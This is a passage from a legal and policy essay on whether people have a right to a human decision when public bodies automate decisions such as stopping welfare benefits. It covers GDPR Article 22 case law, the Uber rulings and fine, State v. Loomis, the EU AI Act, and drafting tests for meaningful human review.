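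How much this matters depends on how often officials accept undeserving appeals and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an office closes claims for lateness and 300 people appeal, of whom 60 had good cause and 240 did not. If officials accept 80 per cent of the deserving appeals, they correct 48 mistakes. If they also accept 10 per cent of the undeserving ones, they make 24 new mistakes, which leaves 24 fewer overall. At 20 per cent, the gains and losses cancel out. But if a wrongly stopped benefit is three times as bad as a wrongly continued one, the appeals do more good than harm until officials accept 60 per cent of the undeserving ones.

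These figures are invented, but they show that the answer depends on how well officials can check what people tell them. A hospital stay is easy to check because there is a discharge letter, but a claim to have been too depressed to open the post is much harder. In the example, 40 people with good cause never appeal.

Huq considers limiting review to people whose scores fall just beyond the cut-off, where new facts are most likely to change the result. That would not help in this case. Cen and Raghavan describe an error they call partial observability, in which two sorts of people look the same in the data, so the system treats them alike. A woman in hospital and a man who forgot both appear as a late form. The software may assign both cases high confidence, but that confidence doesn't reflect facts missing from the data.

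The legal rule matters too. If the regulations had said that a late form always ends the claim, the discharge letter would have been irrelevant, and an official could have done no more than the machine. Huq thinks many decisions are like this. Even an open standard such as "good cause" tends to turn into specific rules (hospital counts, a holiday does not) that a machine can apply. This is a sound warning to drafters, since a right to a human decision achieves little unless the official has some discretion, but it is less convincing as an objection to the right itself. Somebody has to judge the first hospital case before there can be a rule about it, and people will keep missing deadlines for reasons nobody has listed.

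Huq prefers to improve the system, for example by adding a question about hospital stays. That would help later claimants more reliably than leaving each of them to appeal. But the woman has no money this month, and if she could not complain, the office might never learn that the question was missing. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose faults in a system. The two remedies work better together than either does alone.

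People who lose may also benefit from being heard by an official. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice links this opportunity with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that later work has challenged the evidence.

### Receiving a reasoned decision

The right might instead protect an interest in receiving reasons. The argument is that a state may use coercion only on grounds it can state publicly, and that a machine's output has no such grounds, so a person must decide.

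Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court usually doesn't say why it declines to hear an appeal, and legislatures change people's lives without justifying each clause. He thinks a general demand for reasons would bring government to a standstill. He takes a demand limited to criminal justice and welfare more seriously. He answers that the reasons exist, but people settled them earlier, when they chose the system's goal, data and cut-off. Because those reasons are fixed in code, an official cannot invent better-sounding ones afterwards.

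This answer accounts for the rule but not always for its application. "The form was due on 1 March and arrived on 14 March" is a complete reason for calling it late, and the woman can understand it without an official's help. The designers' choices explain why lateness usually matters, but not why it should matter in her case, because nobody has asked whether she had good cause. A refusal letter that addressed that question would have to draw on her circumstances.

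Even so, a duty to give adequate reasons would serve this interest more directly than a right to a human decision. Having an official decide does not guarantee an explanation, and a machine can produce one several pages long. France's 1978 law already covered reasons and human decisions in separate articles.

### Receiving an individualised decision

Suppose the office's records show that 90 per cent of people with late forms had no good excuse, and its software refuses the woman for that reason. She can object that the office judged her on what other people did. An individualised decision would weigh the facts of her own case. The demand for such a decision has roots in Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may be treated merely as a means. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court relied on a similar idea of human dignity when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked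 plane.

General rules are not always unjust, however. Huq points out that nobody objects to seat-belt laws because they ignore the individual driver's skill. He therefore distinguishes predictions from findings about the past, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue now, and a friend who walks past sees a blue screen. If the screen was another colour, the owner has made an unlucky guess, but something must be wrong with the friend's eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depends on what actually happened.

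Huq sees no general objection to using statistical evidence for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court. But when the state penalises people for wrongdoing on statistics alone, they would have received the same penalty whatever they had done, so the penalty does not deter anyone. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no ground for complaint.

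The second half of that answer leaves out the woman's own reason to object. If the office refuses her because most late claimants have no excuse, nothing she did could have changed the outcome, and she can object to that whether or not the state cares about deterrence. Her case is also of the kind Huq finds problematic, since "good cause" is a question about the past and about responsibility.

His other point is harder to answer. A machine can read a discharge letter, and an official can rely on statistics or hunches. The interest is in a decision based on the right kind of evidence, and saying that a person must weigh that evidence is a further claim.

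Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. The argument fits machine learning well, because such systems can only generalise from earlier cases, but it fits human officials less well, since a caseworker who has heard two hundred hospital stories will compare them. Binns also notes that individual justice can conflict with consistency and non-discrimination, and that people may receive unequal amounts of it if the office gives human attention to only some cases. An appeal process that mainly confident people use would produce that inequality.

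Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. In the woman's case, the question changed from whether she had a good reason to whether the form was late. They also warn that people often review a machine's output badly, so an official who is sent the same thin file may still not ask about her reason.

One version of the argument concerns personhood more than evidence. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) examines predictive algorithms in the courts. The law's picture of a person gained its credibility from careful evaluation of that individual, while an algorithm's picture rests on patterns in a population. Geddes argues that if courts come to rely on the algorithm's picture, they change what it means to stand before the law, in a way that conflicts with the law's commitment to individualised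 justice. This may explain why a correct automated decision can still feel wrong. But the same complaint applies to an official who sees the woman only as a typical late claimant.

### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. Huq says the important question about someone like Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. Cen and Raghavan agree that a mistake alone proves little, but deny that a good system is enough. High accuracy is an average, so it does not show that a rule suits a particular person. They argue that the decision-maker should therefore not presume that it does, and should presume that it does not when the possible harm is serious.

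Under their proposal, an office would have to consider three things before it relied on the software to harm someone.

- Harm. The more damage the decision could do, the more the office must do to rule out an exception.
- Individualisation. The office must ask how much relevant information about this person the system used.
- Uncertainty. Some of it comes from missing information, and the office can reduce it by asking. The rest is irreducible, because some things cannot be known in advance.

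To show why the third factor is needed, they imagine a system that decides at birth whether to imprison someone for life because that person may commit murder. Even if the system used every available fact about the newborn, the decision would be indefensible, because too much about the newborn's life is still open. They also imagine a system that decides sentences by flipping a coin. Some defendants would get the right sentence by chance, but even they would have a complaint.

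American law already has a version of the idea for its harshest penalties. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 it extended this reasoning to life sentences without parole for juveniles.

Someone contesting a decision would first have to show that the office had neglected one of the three factors. The office could answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or caused disproportionate harm to others. The claimant could then win by proposing a better procedure without those drawbacks. In the hospital case, the woman could show that the software had no information about why the form was late. The office would struggle to argue that sending her a letter or text message before stopping the payments was too expensive.

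The proposal gives the woman more than a right to a better system, because the office must justify its decision about her. But it does not give her a right to a human decision. The duty to justify applies to a machine as well as to an official who uses one, and a system that asked about her absence and responded properly to her answer could satisfy it. She would also have to know enough about the software to raise the initial challenge, which is a serious weakness in a right meant to relieve claimants of the burden of proof.

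### Effects on power and on the law

Some reasons for keeping people in the process concern society as a whole. Huq considers four.

Human decisions take time, which limits how often a state uses its powers. He gives the example of armed drones, where requiring human involvement might prevent a rapid increase in strikes. Something similar may be true of benefits. An office that needs ten minutes of an official's time to stop a payment will probably stop fewer payments than one that needs none. Whether that is good depends on whether the payments should have been stopped.

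Human involvement might also guard against excessive trust in machines, though Huq thinks regular audits would do this more reliably than complaints from whoever happens to object.

The third concern is that machine learning gives more power to organisations with large amounts of data and computing capacity, above all the state and big companies. Huq shares the concern but doubts that scattered individuals can correct the imbalance with a personal right. Half a century of procedural rights for criminal defendants did not correct it, nor did consent rules for online privacy. A right that the weakest claimants rarely use is unlikely to do better. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, worries that people who hand over moral and political decisions will slowly lose the ability to make them. If so, the remedy would have to reach officials and voters as well as claimants.

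Finally, human decisions help the law to develop. A legislature that writes "good cause" into a statute leaves officials and tribunals to work out its meaning as cases arise. A learning system may change how it classifies late forms without announcing a rule that claimants can rely on. If a tribunal rules that a hospital stay is good cause and publishes the decision, the woman's appeal will help later claimants whose forms are late for the same reason. Huq accepts this benefit but answers that institutions can revise the law in other ways and that a public benefit is a poor basis for an individual right.

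He is right about the legal category, but the individual right can still serve these purposes, because appeals supply the cases from which tribunals make rules. Cen and Raghavan describe another public benefit. If many welfare agencies use the same system, it may wrongly refuse the same people everywhere, and those refusals then become data for the next version. Human officials make mistakes too, but different officials make different ones, so somebody refused in one place may be accepted in another.

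### What language models change

Many of these arguments depend on the machine being unable to consider what a person tells it. Huq wrote about scoring systems, and Cen and Raghavan still assumed in 2022 that such systems could not take in new kinds of information. A language model can, so the woman could upload her discharge letter and explain what happened. The model could ask whether anyone might have posted the form for her, assess her answer under the "good cause" standard, and write a decision that deals with each point, all within a few minutes.

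This removes the second step in the argument from giving reasons, that only a person can take the information in. It also weakens the arguments about reasoned and individualised decisions, since the model can write reasons about her case and use evidence that concerns only her. In some respects she might get a better hearing than she would from a busy official. Supporters of the right who rely on the machine's inability to take in what she tells it now have to argue that the model does this badly, which is a claim about performance that tests can refute.

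Language models also undermine the boundary that Huq drew around factual predictions. An agency that respected the boundary would let officials decide what counts as "good cause", but technical limits no longer require this. The boundary therefore needs a moral or legal defence, which Huq hoped to avoid.

Better writing by models does not affect the argument from reciprocity, because a model will never depend on a disability benefit or miss a deadline through being in hospital. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez published their second article in response to the spread of generative AI, but they had designed the argument from the start to hold even as machines improved.

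The argument from responsibility also holds, but only in part. If responsibility means that somebody pays compensation or corrects the mistake, the agency can take it on whether an official or a model made the decision. If it means that someone has considered the woman's case and is prepared to defend the refusal as right, the agency needs a person. A tribunal can ask an official what they took into account and why they disbelieved her. It can put the same questions to a model, but its answers are no more reliable as an account of the decision than its written reasons. An official may also give a false or flattering account, but could lose their job or reputation for it.

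Both arguments apply mainly when the state proposes to refuse, blame or punish, so neither requires a person to decide every case. If the model would accept the woman's late form, nobody needs to answer to her for that decision.

### Shany's case for a new human right

States have adopted the right despite philosophical doubts, and Yuval Shany argues that it is on its way to becoming a human right in international law. Making it a human right would extend it to everyone, prevent anyone from losing it through their status or conduct, and require states to protect people from violations by companies as well as by officials. In his essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Shany looks for the three kinds of justification that have usually supported new human rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support.

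*How Technological Advances Can Reveal Rights*, by Parker and Danks, offers an explanation of how a new technology could give rise to a human right. An interest can exist for a long time without needing a duty to protect it. Following a suspect for weeks used to take many police officers, so the police did it only when they had a strong reason. Cheap GPS trackers removed that safeguard and created the need for a legal limit. Similarly, stopping a benefit used to require an official's attention. If claimants always had an interest in that attention, automation could turn the interest into a right. The right would then be new but grounded in an older interest. Someone would still have to show that the interest is important enough to justify it.

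The moral claims that Shany collects from laws and their explanatory documents concern arbitrary power, lack of accountability, exclusion from the decision, discrimination, and machines that lack empathy and process only people's "data shadows". These claims link the right to values that human-rights law already protects. They do not show that a human decision is the best way to protect those values, a claim Huq disputes, or that a separate right is necessary. Langford examines automated decisions under two existing rights, to social security and to a fair trial, and a woman who has lost a disability benefit might start with those.

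The analysis of the problem cites the rapid spread of AI, its uncertain effects, and worrying uses such as facial recognition in policing and predictions that assist judges. This can show that there is a problem for regulators to address. It is weaker as a cost-benefit analysis, which the test is supposed to include, because if the effects of automation are uncertain, so are the benefits of restricting it. The most alarming examples also come from particular fields, so they support limited bans better than a right covering every public decision.

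Political support is the easiest to document. China's 2021 data-protection law lets people reject some decisions made solely by machine. The African Union's data-protection convention, which includes a version of the right, came into force in June 2023 with 15 participating states. A revised Council of Europe convention that also includes a version had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed by December 2023. *The right to human decision* reports that political bodies governing most of the world's population have endorsed the right, but adds that the proposals have attracted little public attention.

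Such a list shows that governments find the idea acceptable, but not that they agree on what it means, because some texts contain a ban, others an opt-out and others an appeal. Support can also shrink, as it did when the United States dropped its federal opt-out and the United Kingdom relaxed its rules. In 2023 Shany himself considered political support the least developed part of the case, because the right's supporters did not usually claim to have it broadly. The GDPR also lets people consent to automated decisions or accept them as part of a contract. Human rights can have limits, but it is hard to call a right inalienable if people can sign it away in a contract.

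All three tests also share a limit. According to Shany's *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), they are mostly descriptive. They reflect how advocates and lawmakers have justified new rights in the past, not what ought to count as a good justification. Someone could accept every fact in his argument and still think that states were making a mistake. Knowing that the right passes the tests would help a lawyer predict whether courts and UN bodies will recognise it, but would be much less useful to a legislator deciding whether to vote for it. Shany's white paper on an international AI bill of human rights recommends non-binding instruments for now, which suits a right whose content is still unsettled.

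### Matching the interests to the forms

Huq persuasively concludes that no single interest justifies a general right, but a statute can rest on several interests and protect different ones at different stages of the same decision.

| Interest | Form that serves it | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Opt-out for interviews and help with forms | The woman chooses whether to explain her illness to a person or a machine |
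| Giving reasons | Appeal to a person who can accept new evidence | An official reads the discharge letter and can accept the late form |
| Receiving a reasoned decision | None of the three; a duty to give reasons | The letter says why the office did not find good cause |
| Receiving an individualised decision | Ban on refusals based only on other people's records; appeal for the rest | The office must ask why the form was late before it stops the money |
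| Judgment by someone who could be in the same position | Ban, limited to blame and severe penalties | Applies if the office accuses her of fraud |
| Wider effects on power and law | No individual form is enough; audits and published appeal decisions | A ruling on hospital stays binds the office in later cases |

The opt-out suits the interest in participation because people differ over whether they would rather talk to a person, and a ban would make that choice for them. It is a poor fit for the interest in giving reasons, since the woman does not know on 1 February that she will need to explain anything. An appeal solves that problem only if the reviewer can look beyond the original file and the rules leave some discretion. Otherwise the official can only treat the form as late, as the machine did.

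The ban on refusals based only on other people's records does not require a human decision in every case. A language model that had read the discharge letter would comply with the ban. A legislature that also wants a human decision should base the right on reciprocity or responsibility and say so, because courts will otherwise have to guess whether a machine that takes account of the person's own evidence is good enough.

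## Defining what counts as a human decision

Courts and regulators have since done more to answer Huq's complaint that nobody has defined the right than to answer his other objections. They have become fairly good at recognising what is not a human decision, such as a clerk's signature on a result the clerk never examined, but have said much less about what counts as one. A drafter can't leave that definition to them, because an office has to know in advance what its staff must do.

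### When the person comes in

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Taken literally, it would cover no decisions, since people are involved in every system. Huq therefore makes the right depend on when a person judges, either after the machine has classified the particular claimant or instead of the machine.

Huq compares the choice of when humans exercise judgment to the choice between a rule and a standard. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature decides in advance how fast people may drive, whereas "drive with reasonable care" is a standard because a court decides what it required after a crash. People who demand a human decision want some of the judgment to happen late, when the facts of their own case can be considered.

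This definition does not depend on how engineers build software. In 2020 Huq thought a purely machine-made system was out of reach, though he allowed this could change. If software began to design other software without human help, a refused claimant would be no worse off in this respect, since in both cases nobody has looked at her claim.

Huq leaves open whether the person must reconsider the decision on its merits or only check that the procedure ran properly. In the hospital case, an official who only checks the procedure will find that the software read the date correctly, while one who reconsiders the merits will ask whether the woman had good cause. A right to only a procedural check would not help her, so a statute should require reconsideration on the merits.

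The word "after" also needs correcting, because a person can judge a case before the machine acts. Suppose a trained assessor spends an hour with a disabled man and awards points for how far he can walk and whether he can cook. A program then adds up the points and issues the award. No person acts after the program, but the assessor has judged the case, and adding up the points requires no judgment. It would be different if the program also weighed the assessor's points against a fraud score, because the outcome could then depend on something no person had considered. The test is whether someone has judged everything in the case that called for judgment. Timing is a good but imperfect guide to this, since a person who acts before the machine cannot have considered what the machine adds.

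### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the right in four paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 contains the right, which applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, so the benefits office clearly meets that condition. Criminal investigations fall outside the GDPR.

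For years it was unclear whether paragraph 1 was a ban or an opt-out. A "right not to be subject to" something sounds like a right that a person has to invoke, and Huq read it as an opt-out on its face. The Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of Europe's privacy regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, read it as a prohibition. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the Working Party and held that the paragraph is a "prohibition in principle". Nobody has to invoke it individually, so the woman in the hospital case would not need to know that it exists.

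Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office does not usually have a contract with its claimants. Consent is doubtful too, because someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse, and Huq questions whether a welfare agency could obtain it as routinely as a company might. That leaves authorisation by law, so a legislature can lift Article 22's ban for public bodies, provided that the law contains "suitable measures" to protect people.

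Under paragraph 3, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. But its wording applies these safeguards only to the contract and consent exceptions, which matter least to public bodies. The Court largely fixed this in *OQ v Land Hessen*, holding that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same three safeguards. Such a law must also require the organisation to use sound statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. A claimant who read only paragraph 3 would miss these requirements, so a new statute should state the safeguards for public decisions in plain words.

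Paragraph 4 restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including health data. Automated decisions within the exceptions may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. Almost every decision about disability benefit falls under paragraph 4.

Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person takes a real part in it before it is issued. Where the article does apply, one of its safeguards is that a person steps in afterwards at the claimant's request. As under the UK's 2025 Act, once an official has been meaningfully involved, the claimant can no longer demand that another one review the decision and has only the ordinary appeals.

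The article does not describe what either person must do. The Working Party tried to explain this in guidelines it adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A person who intervenes should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the claimant has added. This last point helps the woman in the hospital case most, because it obliges the reviewer to read her discharge letter.

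The guidelines are persuasive but do not bind courts. They also do not specify how long a review should take, and review time is probably the first thing an office under pressure will cut.

### How courts and regulators have read "solely"

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case, was the first in which the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions.

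The Court held that SCHUFA's score was itself an automated decision. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays a "determining role" and significantly affects the person.

The Court moved the decision back to the moment when the score was created, so a bank clerk who acted later could no longer make the decision human. It did not exactly redefine "solely", and had no need to, since nobody disputed that software alone produced the score. Its main reason was practical. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

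A welfare office is in the bank's position if it buys fraud scores from a company and stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score. The company's score would probably count as an automated decision, even if an official signs the letters. The answer is less clear if the office calculates the scores itself. The Court reasoned from a situation with three parties, and an office that does its own scoring, unlike the bank, has the information the claimant needs. The dispute would then probably be about whether the official had a real part in the decision.

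In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's dismissals of four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, were solely automated decisions even though staff had been involved. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the software's findings, and the lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023). The case was one of three linked cases that drivers brought against Uber and a rival ride-hailing company, Ola, with the support of the non-profit Worker Info Exchange.

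The court also took a broad view of what counts as a decision. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists among the decisions assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for probable fraud and deactivating their accounts on suspicion. A single ride matters little to a driver, but how a system assigns rides determines the driver's earnings. A benefits office makes comparable choices when its software selects claims for fraud checks. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the companies could not use trade secrets as grounds for refusing to explain their decisions.

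The largest sanction so far under Article 22 also fell on Uber. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber's software suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped the practices and has appealed against the fine.

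Two points in the case also apply to public bodies. The authority treated temporary suspensions as significant decisions because drivers lost their income while their accounts were blocked. The same reasoning would cover an office that pauses a benefit while it investigates, even though officials may not regard the pause as a decision. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also said that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). On that view, a quick and fair appeal does not make an unlawful automated decision lawful.

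The fine gives little guidance on how thorough a review must be, however. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the ground as the "complete absence" of human intervention. Uber disputes this and says that its policies include human reviews. If the courts uphold the fine on that ground, they will have ruled on the easy case, in which nobody reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam judgments dealt with a harder case, in which a person's review was inadequate, but they don't establish how much review would have been enough either.

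### "Determinative": the Loomis test

In American law, the question has been how much weight a score carries in a decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not examine how the tool worked, and that it scored him using data about groups. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge because he could dispute the tool's inputs, which were only public records and his own answers, and because the judge had also relied on other factors. But the court held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised in the community.

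The trigger "determinative" covers more decisions than "solely" does. It includes a case where a judge reads the whole file and hears the lawyers but then lets the score determine the outcome, which would not count as a solely automated decision.

It is hard to prove that a score was determinative, because that depends on what the judge would have done without it, and the main evidence is the judge's own account. Any judge can say that the other factors would have led to the same sentence, and may well believe it, since people are not good at telling which of several facts persuaded them.

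In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice relied instead on what lenders did across many cases. This avoids having to read one person's mind, but it does not suit rare decisions. A high rate of agreement with a machine also does not prove that officials are deferring to it, because they may agree when it is right. A statute could use the pattern of decisions as the test in offices that decide thousands of claims, and the decision-maker's reasons in courts and other places where each case is different.

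### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects, then lists exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The Commission's version would instead allow organisations to take such decisions only in those three situations.

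"Never, except in these three cases" and "only in these three cases" forbid the same decisions, although Rijo describes the change as an attempt to alter the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. The substantive change concerns contracts. A customer can currently argue that a bank did not need to automate a decision because a member of staff could have made it. Under the proposal, that argument would fail. Little would change for a benefits office, because it relies on authorisation by law.

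Dropping the word "right" might have more effect outside the courtroom. Article 22 is the best-known text that describes protection from automated decisions as a right. People who hope states will come to recognise a human right to a human decision would lose their leading example.

The member states' governments agreed their own position on the package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament must also agree before the wording can change, so offices must follow the 2016 text for now. Anyone borrowing from Article 22 should take the safeguards from both the Court's judgment and paragraph 3. The Commission's proposal leaves "solely" undefined, and the cases on symbolic review would remain just as important if it passed.

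### What is left of the objection

Critics call the right ill-defined for several reasons. One is that the idea makes no sense because people are involved in every system. Huq raises this difficulty and largely solves it with his point about timing. Another is that "meaningful" is vague, which is true, but courts manage with other vague terms such as "reasonable care" and "good cause". The Amsterdam judges had little trouble recognising a symbolic review once they had the facts.

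The more serious complaint is that claimants will seldom have those facts, because a refusal letter with an official's name on it looks the same whether the official spent an hour on the case or ten seconds. Huq quotes Michael Veale and Lilian Edwards, who say that how to assess the Working Party's test in practice is a "significant grey area."

The GDPR's remedy is partly circular. People can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, request meaningful information about the logic involved. But the duty to explain the logic is certain only for decisions that Article 22 covers. An organisation that believes its staff are meaningfully involved will answer that it makes no such decisions, and the person asking will not get the information that might prove it wrong.

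Figures for the whole office can help show whether officials are really making the decisions. Suppose the benefits software proposes 30,000 refusals in a year, 5,000 of them wrong, and officials must sign off each one. If they overrule the software 150 times, they have corrected at most 3 per cent of the wrong refusals. A claimant could not discover this from her own letter, but an auditor could if somebody had rechecked a sample to estimate how many refusals were wrong. A statute should require the office to record how often officials disagree with the software and how long they spend on a case, and to publish the totals. If a claimant challenges a decision, the office should have to prove that a person made it, much as California's employers must prove that they did not rely primarily on software.

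### Saying what the person is there to do

Even a well-recorded review can fail if nobody has decided what it is for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price set out nine roles that a person might play alongside a machine. They warn against adding a person just to make up for a machine's weakness, on the assumption that the pair will have the strengths of both. Five of the roles bear directly on public decisions about individuals.

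| Role | What the official does in the hospital case | What the statute has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds that the software missed a good reason for lateness | New evidence, and power to change the result |
| Justificatory | Explains why the reason was or was not good enough | A duty to write reasons |
| Dignitary | Listens to the woman and treats her as someone worth hearing | A conversation, if she wants one |
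| Accountability | Answers to a tribunal for the outcome | A named official with real control |
| Friction | Slows the office down before it stops a payment | A step that the office cannot skip or automate |

The other four are a backstop who takes over when the system fails, a go-between who helps people use it, a "warm body" whose job the law wants to preserve, and a stand-in whose presence shows that the organisation has done something about the problem. A law that requires "human involvement" without saying what the human is for requires only a stand-in, though nobody would write that role into a statute on purpose.

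The roles can conflict. An official who is there to catch mistakes should probably concentrate on doubtful cases and may never need to meet the claimant, while one who is there to listen has to meet even people whose cases are hopeless. Accountability causes particular trouble when it is the official's only role, because a named official who takes the blame for a system's mistakes but has ten minutes a day to look for them protects the agency more than the claimant.

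The human's role should depend on the interest that the law protects. If the law is meant to protect people from errors, it needs a human in the corrective role, and who talks to whom matters less. If it rests on the idea that nobody should be condemned except by someone who could one day be in their place, it needs a person who is fully responsible for the outcome, and having someone review the machine's work is not enough.

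### A checklist for drafters

The cases and guidance suggest five requirements. The first four have some basis in existing law, while the last is largely missing from it.

1. Timing. The person judges the case once everything that will affect the outcome is available, including the machine's output if there is one. For serious refusals this should happen before the decision takes effect.
2. Power to change the result. The person may reach any outcome that the law allows, and needs nobody's permission to disagree with the machine. A rule that officials must justify each disagreement but not each agreement takes away part of this power.
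3. Information. The person has the evidence behind the output and anything that the claimant wants to add. A score and a recommendation are not enough.
4. Competence. The person knows the law on the subject and understands what the system can and cannot take into account.
5. Time. The workload leaves enough time for the questions that the case raises. A fixed number of minutes is a poor rule, because a missing signature takes seconds to check and a disputed illness may take an afternoon.

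A definition could read: "A person makes a decision if that person has examined the facts of the case, including any that the individual has put forward, was free to reach a different outcome, and can justify the outcome without referring to the output of an automated system." The last condition matters most because it allows officials to use software but not to give its output as their reason.

The three cases below get harder as they go on.

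An official who confirms 200 software-generated refusals in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. That is too little time to open a file, let alone consider whether someone had good cause. The official may have years of experience and full legal power to disagree, and the review comes at the right stage, after the software has finished. But unless the refusals concern something as simple as a missing signature, the software made these decisions, and a court that followed the Amsterdam judgment would probably reach the same conclusion.

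Nevada's unemployment appeals are harder to classify. The state's employment department worked with Google on a tool that drafts a ruling from the transcript of an appeal hearing. A human referee then reviews and signs the ruling. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that officials expected the tool to cut the time needed to write a ruling from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases. The referee does well on most of the list, having legal training, access to the evidence and the power to rewrite the draft. The difficulty is that writing a ruling can be part of judging the case. Some of the work saved needs no judgment, such as typing out the procedural history. But people often discover that an argument doesn't work when they try to write it down, and a referee who starts from a fluent draft may never reach that point. Whether referees defer to such drafts needs to be tested. A law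 could reduce the risk by requiring referees to record the outcome and their main findings of fact before they open the draft, so that the tool writes up a decision a person has already made.

In the last case, the agency has not installed any software. A caseworker isn't sure whether a hospital stay counts as good cause for a late form, so she asks a chatbot, reads the answer and decides. Formally she meets every requirement, and a law on automated decisions would have no official system to regulate. She made the decision if she only asked where to find the rule, then looked it up and applied it to the discharge letter. But if she pasted in the whole case file, asked whether to stop the payments and copied out the answer, the chatbot made the decision, just as a scoring system would have, and her employer may not know.

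In 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge had put questions to ChatGPT while ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had turned to the chatbot only after reaching a decision. Deciding before consulting a chatbot is a sensible rule for officials too, at least for questions about the outcome, but it is difficult to enforce because only the caseworker knows what she thought before she typed the question. An agency can at least require her to keep the question and the answer in the file, where the claimant and a tribunal can read them.

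## Meeting the EU AI Act's duties in a public body

Article 22 of the GDPR mostly stops applying once an official takes a real part in a decision. The EU AI Act regulates the system itself, regardless of who makes the decision. It places some duties on the system's supplier (the "provider") and others on the organisation that uses it under its own authority (the "deployer").

Suppose the benefits office wants to buy software that learns from past claims and predicts which new ones are ineligible. Most of the duties it would face were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that July postponed them to December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked, which is useful because many guides still give the old dates.

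### Is the system high-risk?

The Act applies only to artificial intelligence, meaning systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other output. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Norway's housing-benefit program of 1972 would fall outside the Act, and the software in the hospital case probably would too, because it only compared a date with a deadline. The GDPR still covers such programs. A right to a human decision that borrowed the AI Act's scope would therefore miss the kind of automation that stopped the woman's payments.

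A scoring system trained on past claims is clearly AI, so the next step is to look at what it is used for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including policing, migration and the courts, and names particular uses within each. The office's software plainly fits one of these uses, which covers AI used by or for a public authority to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

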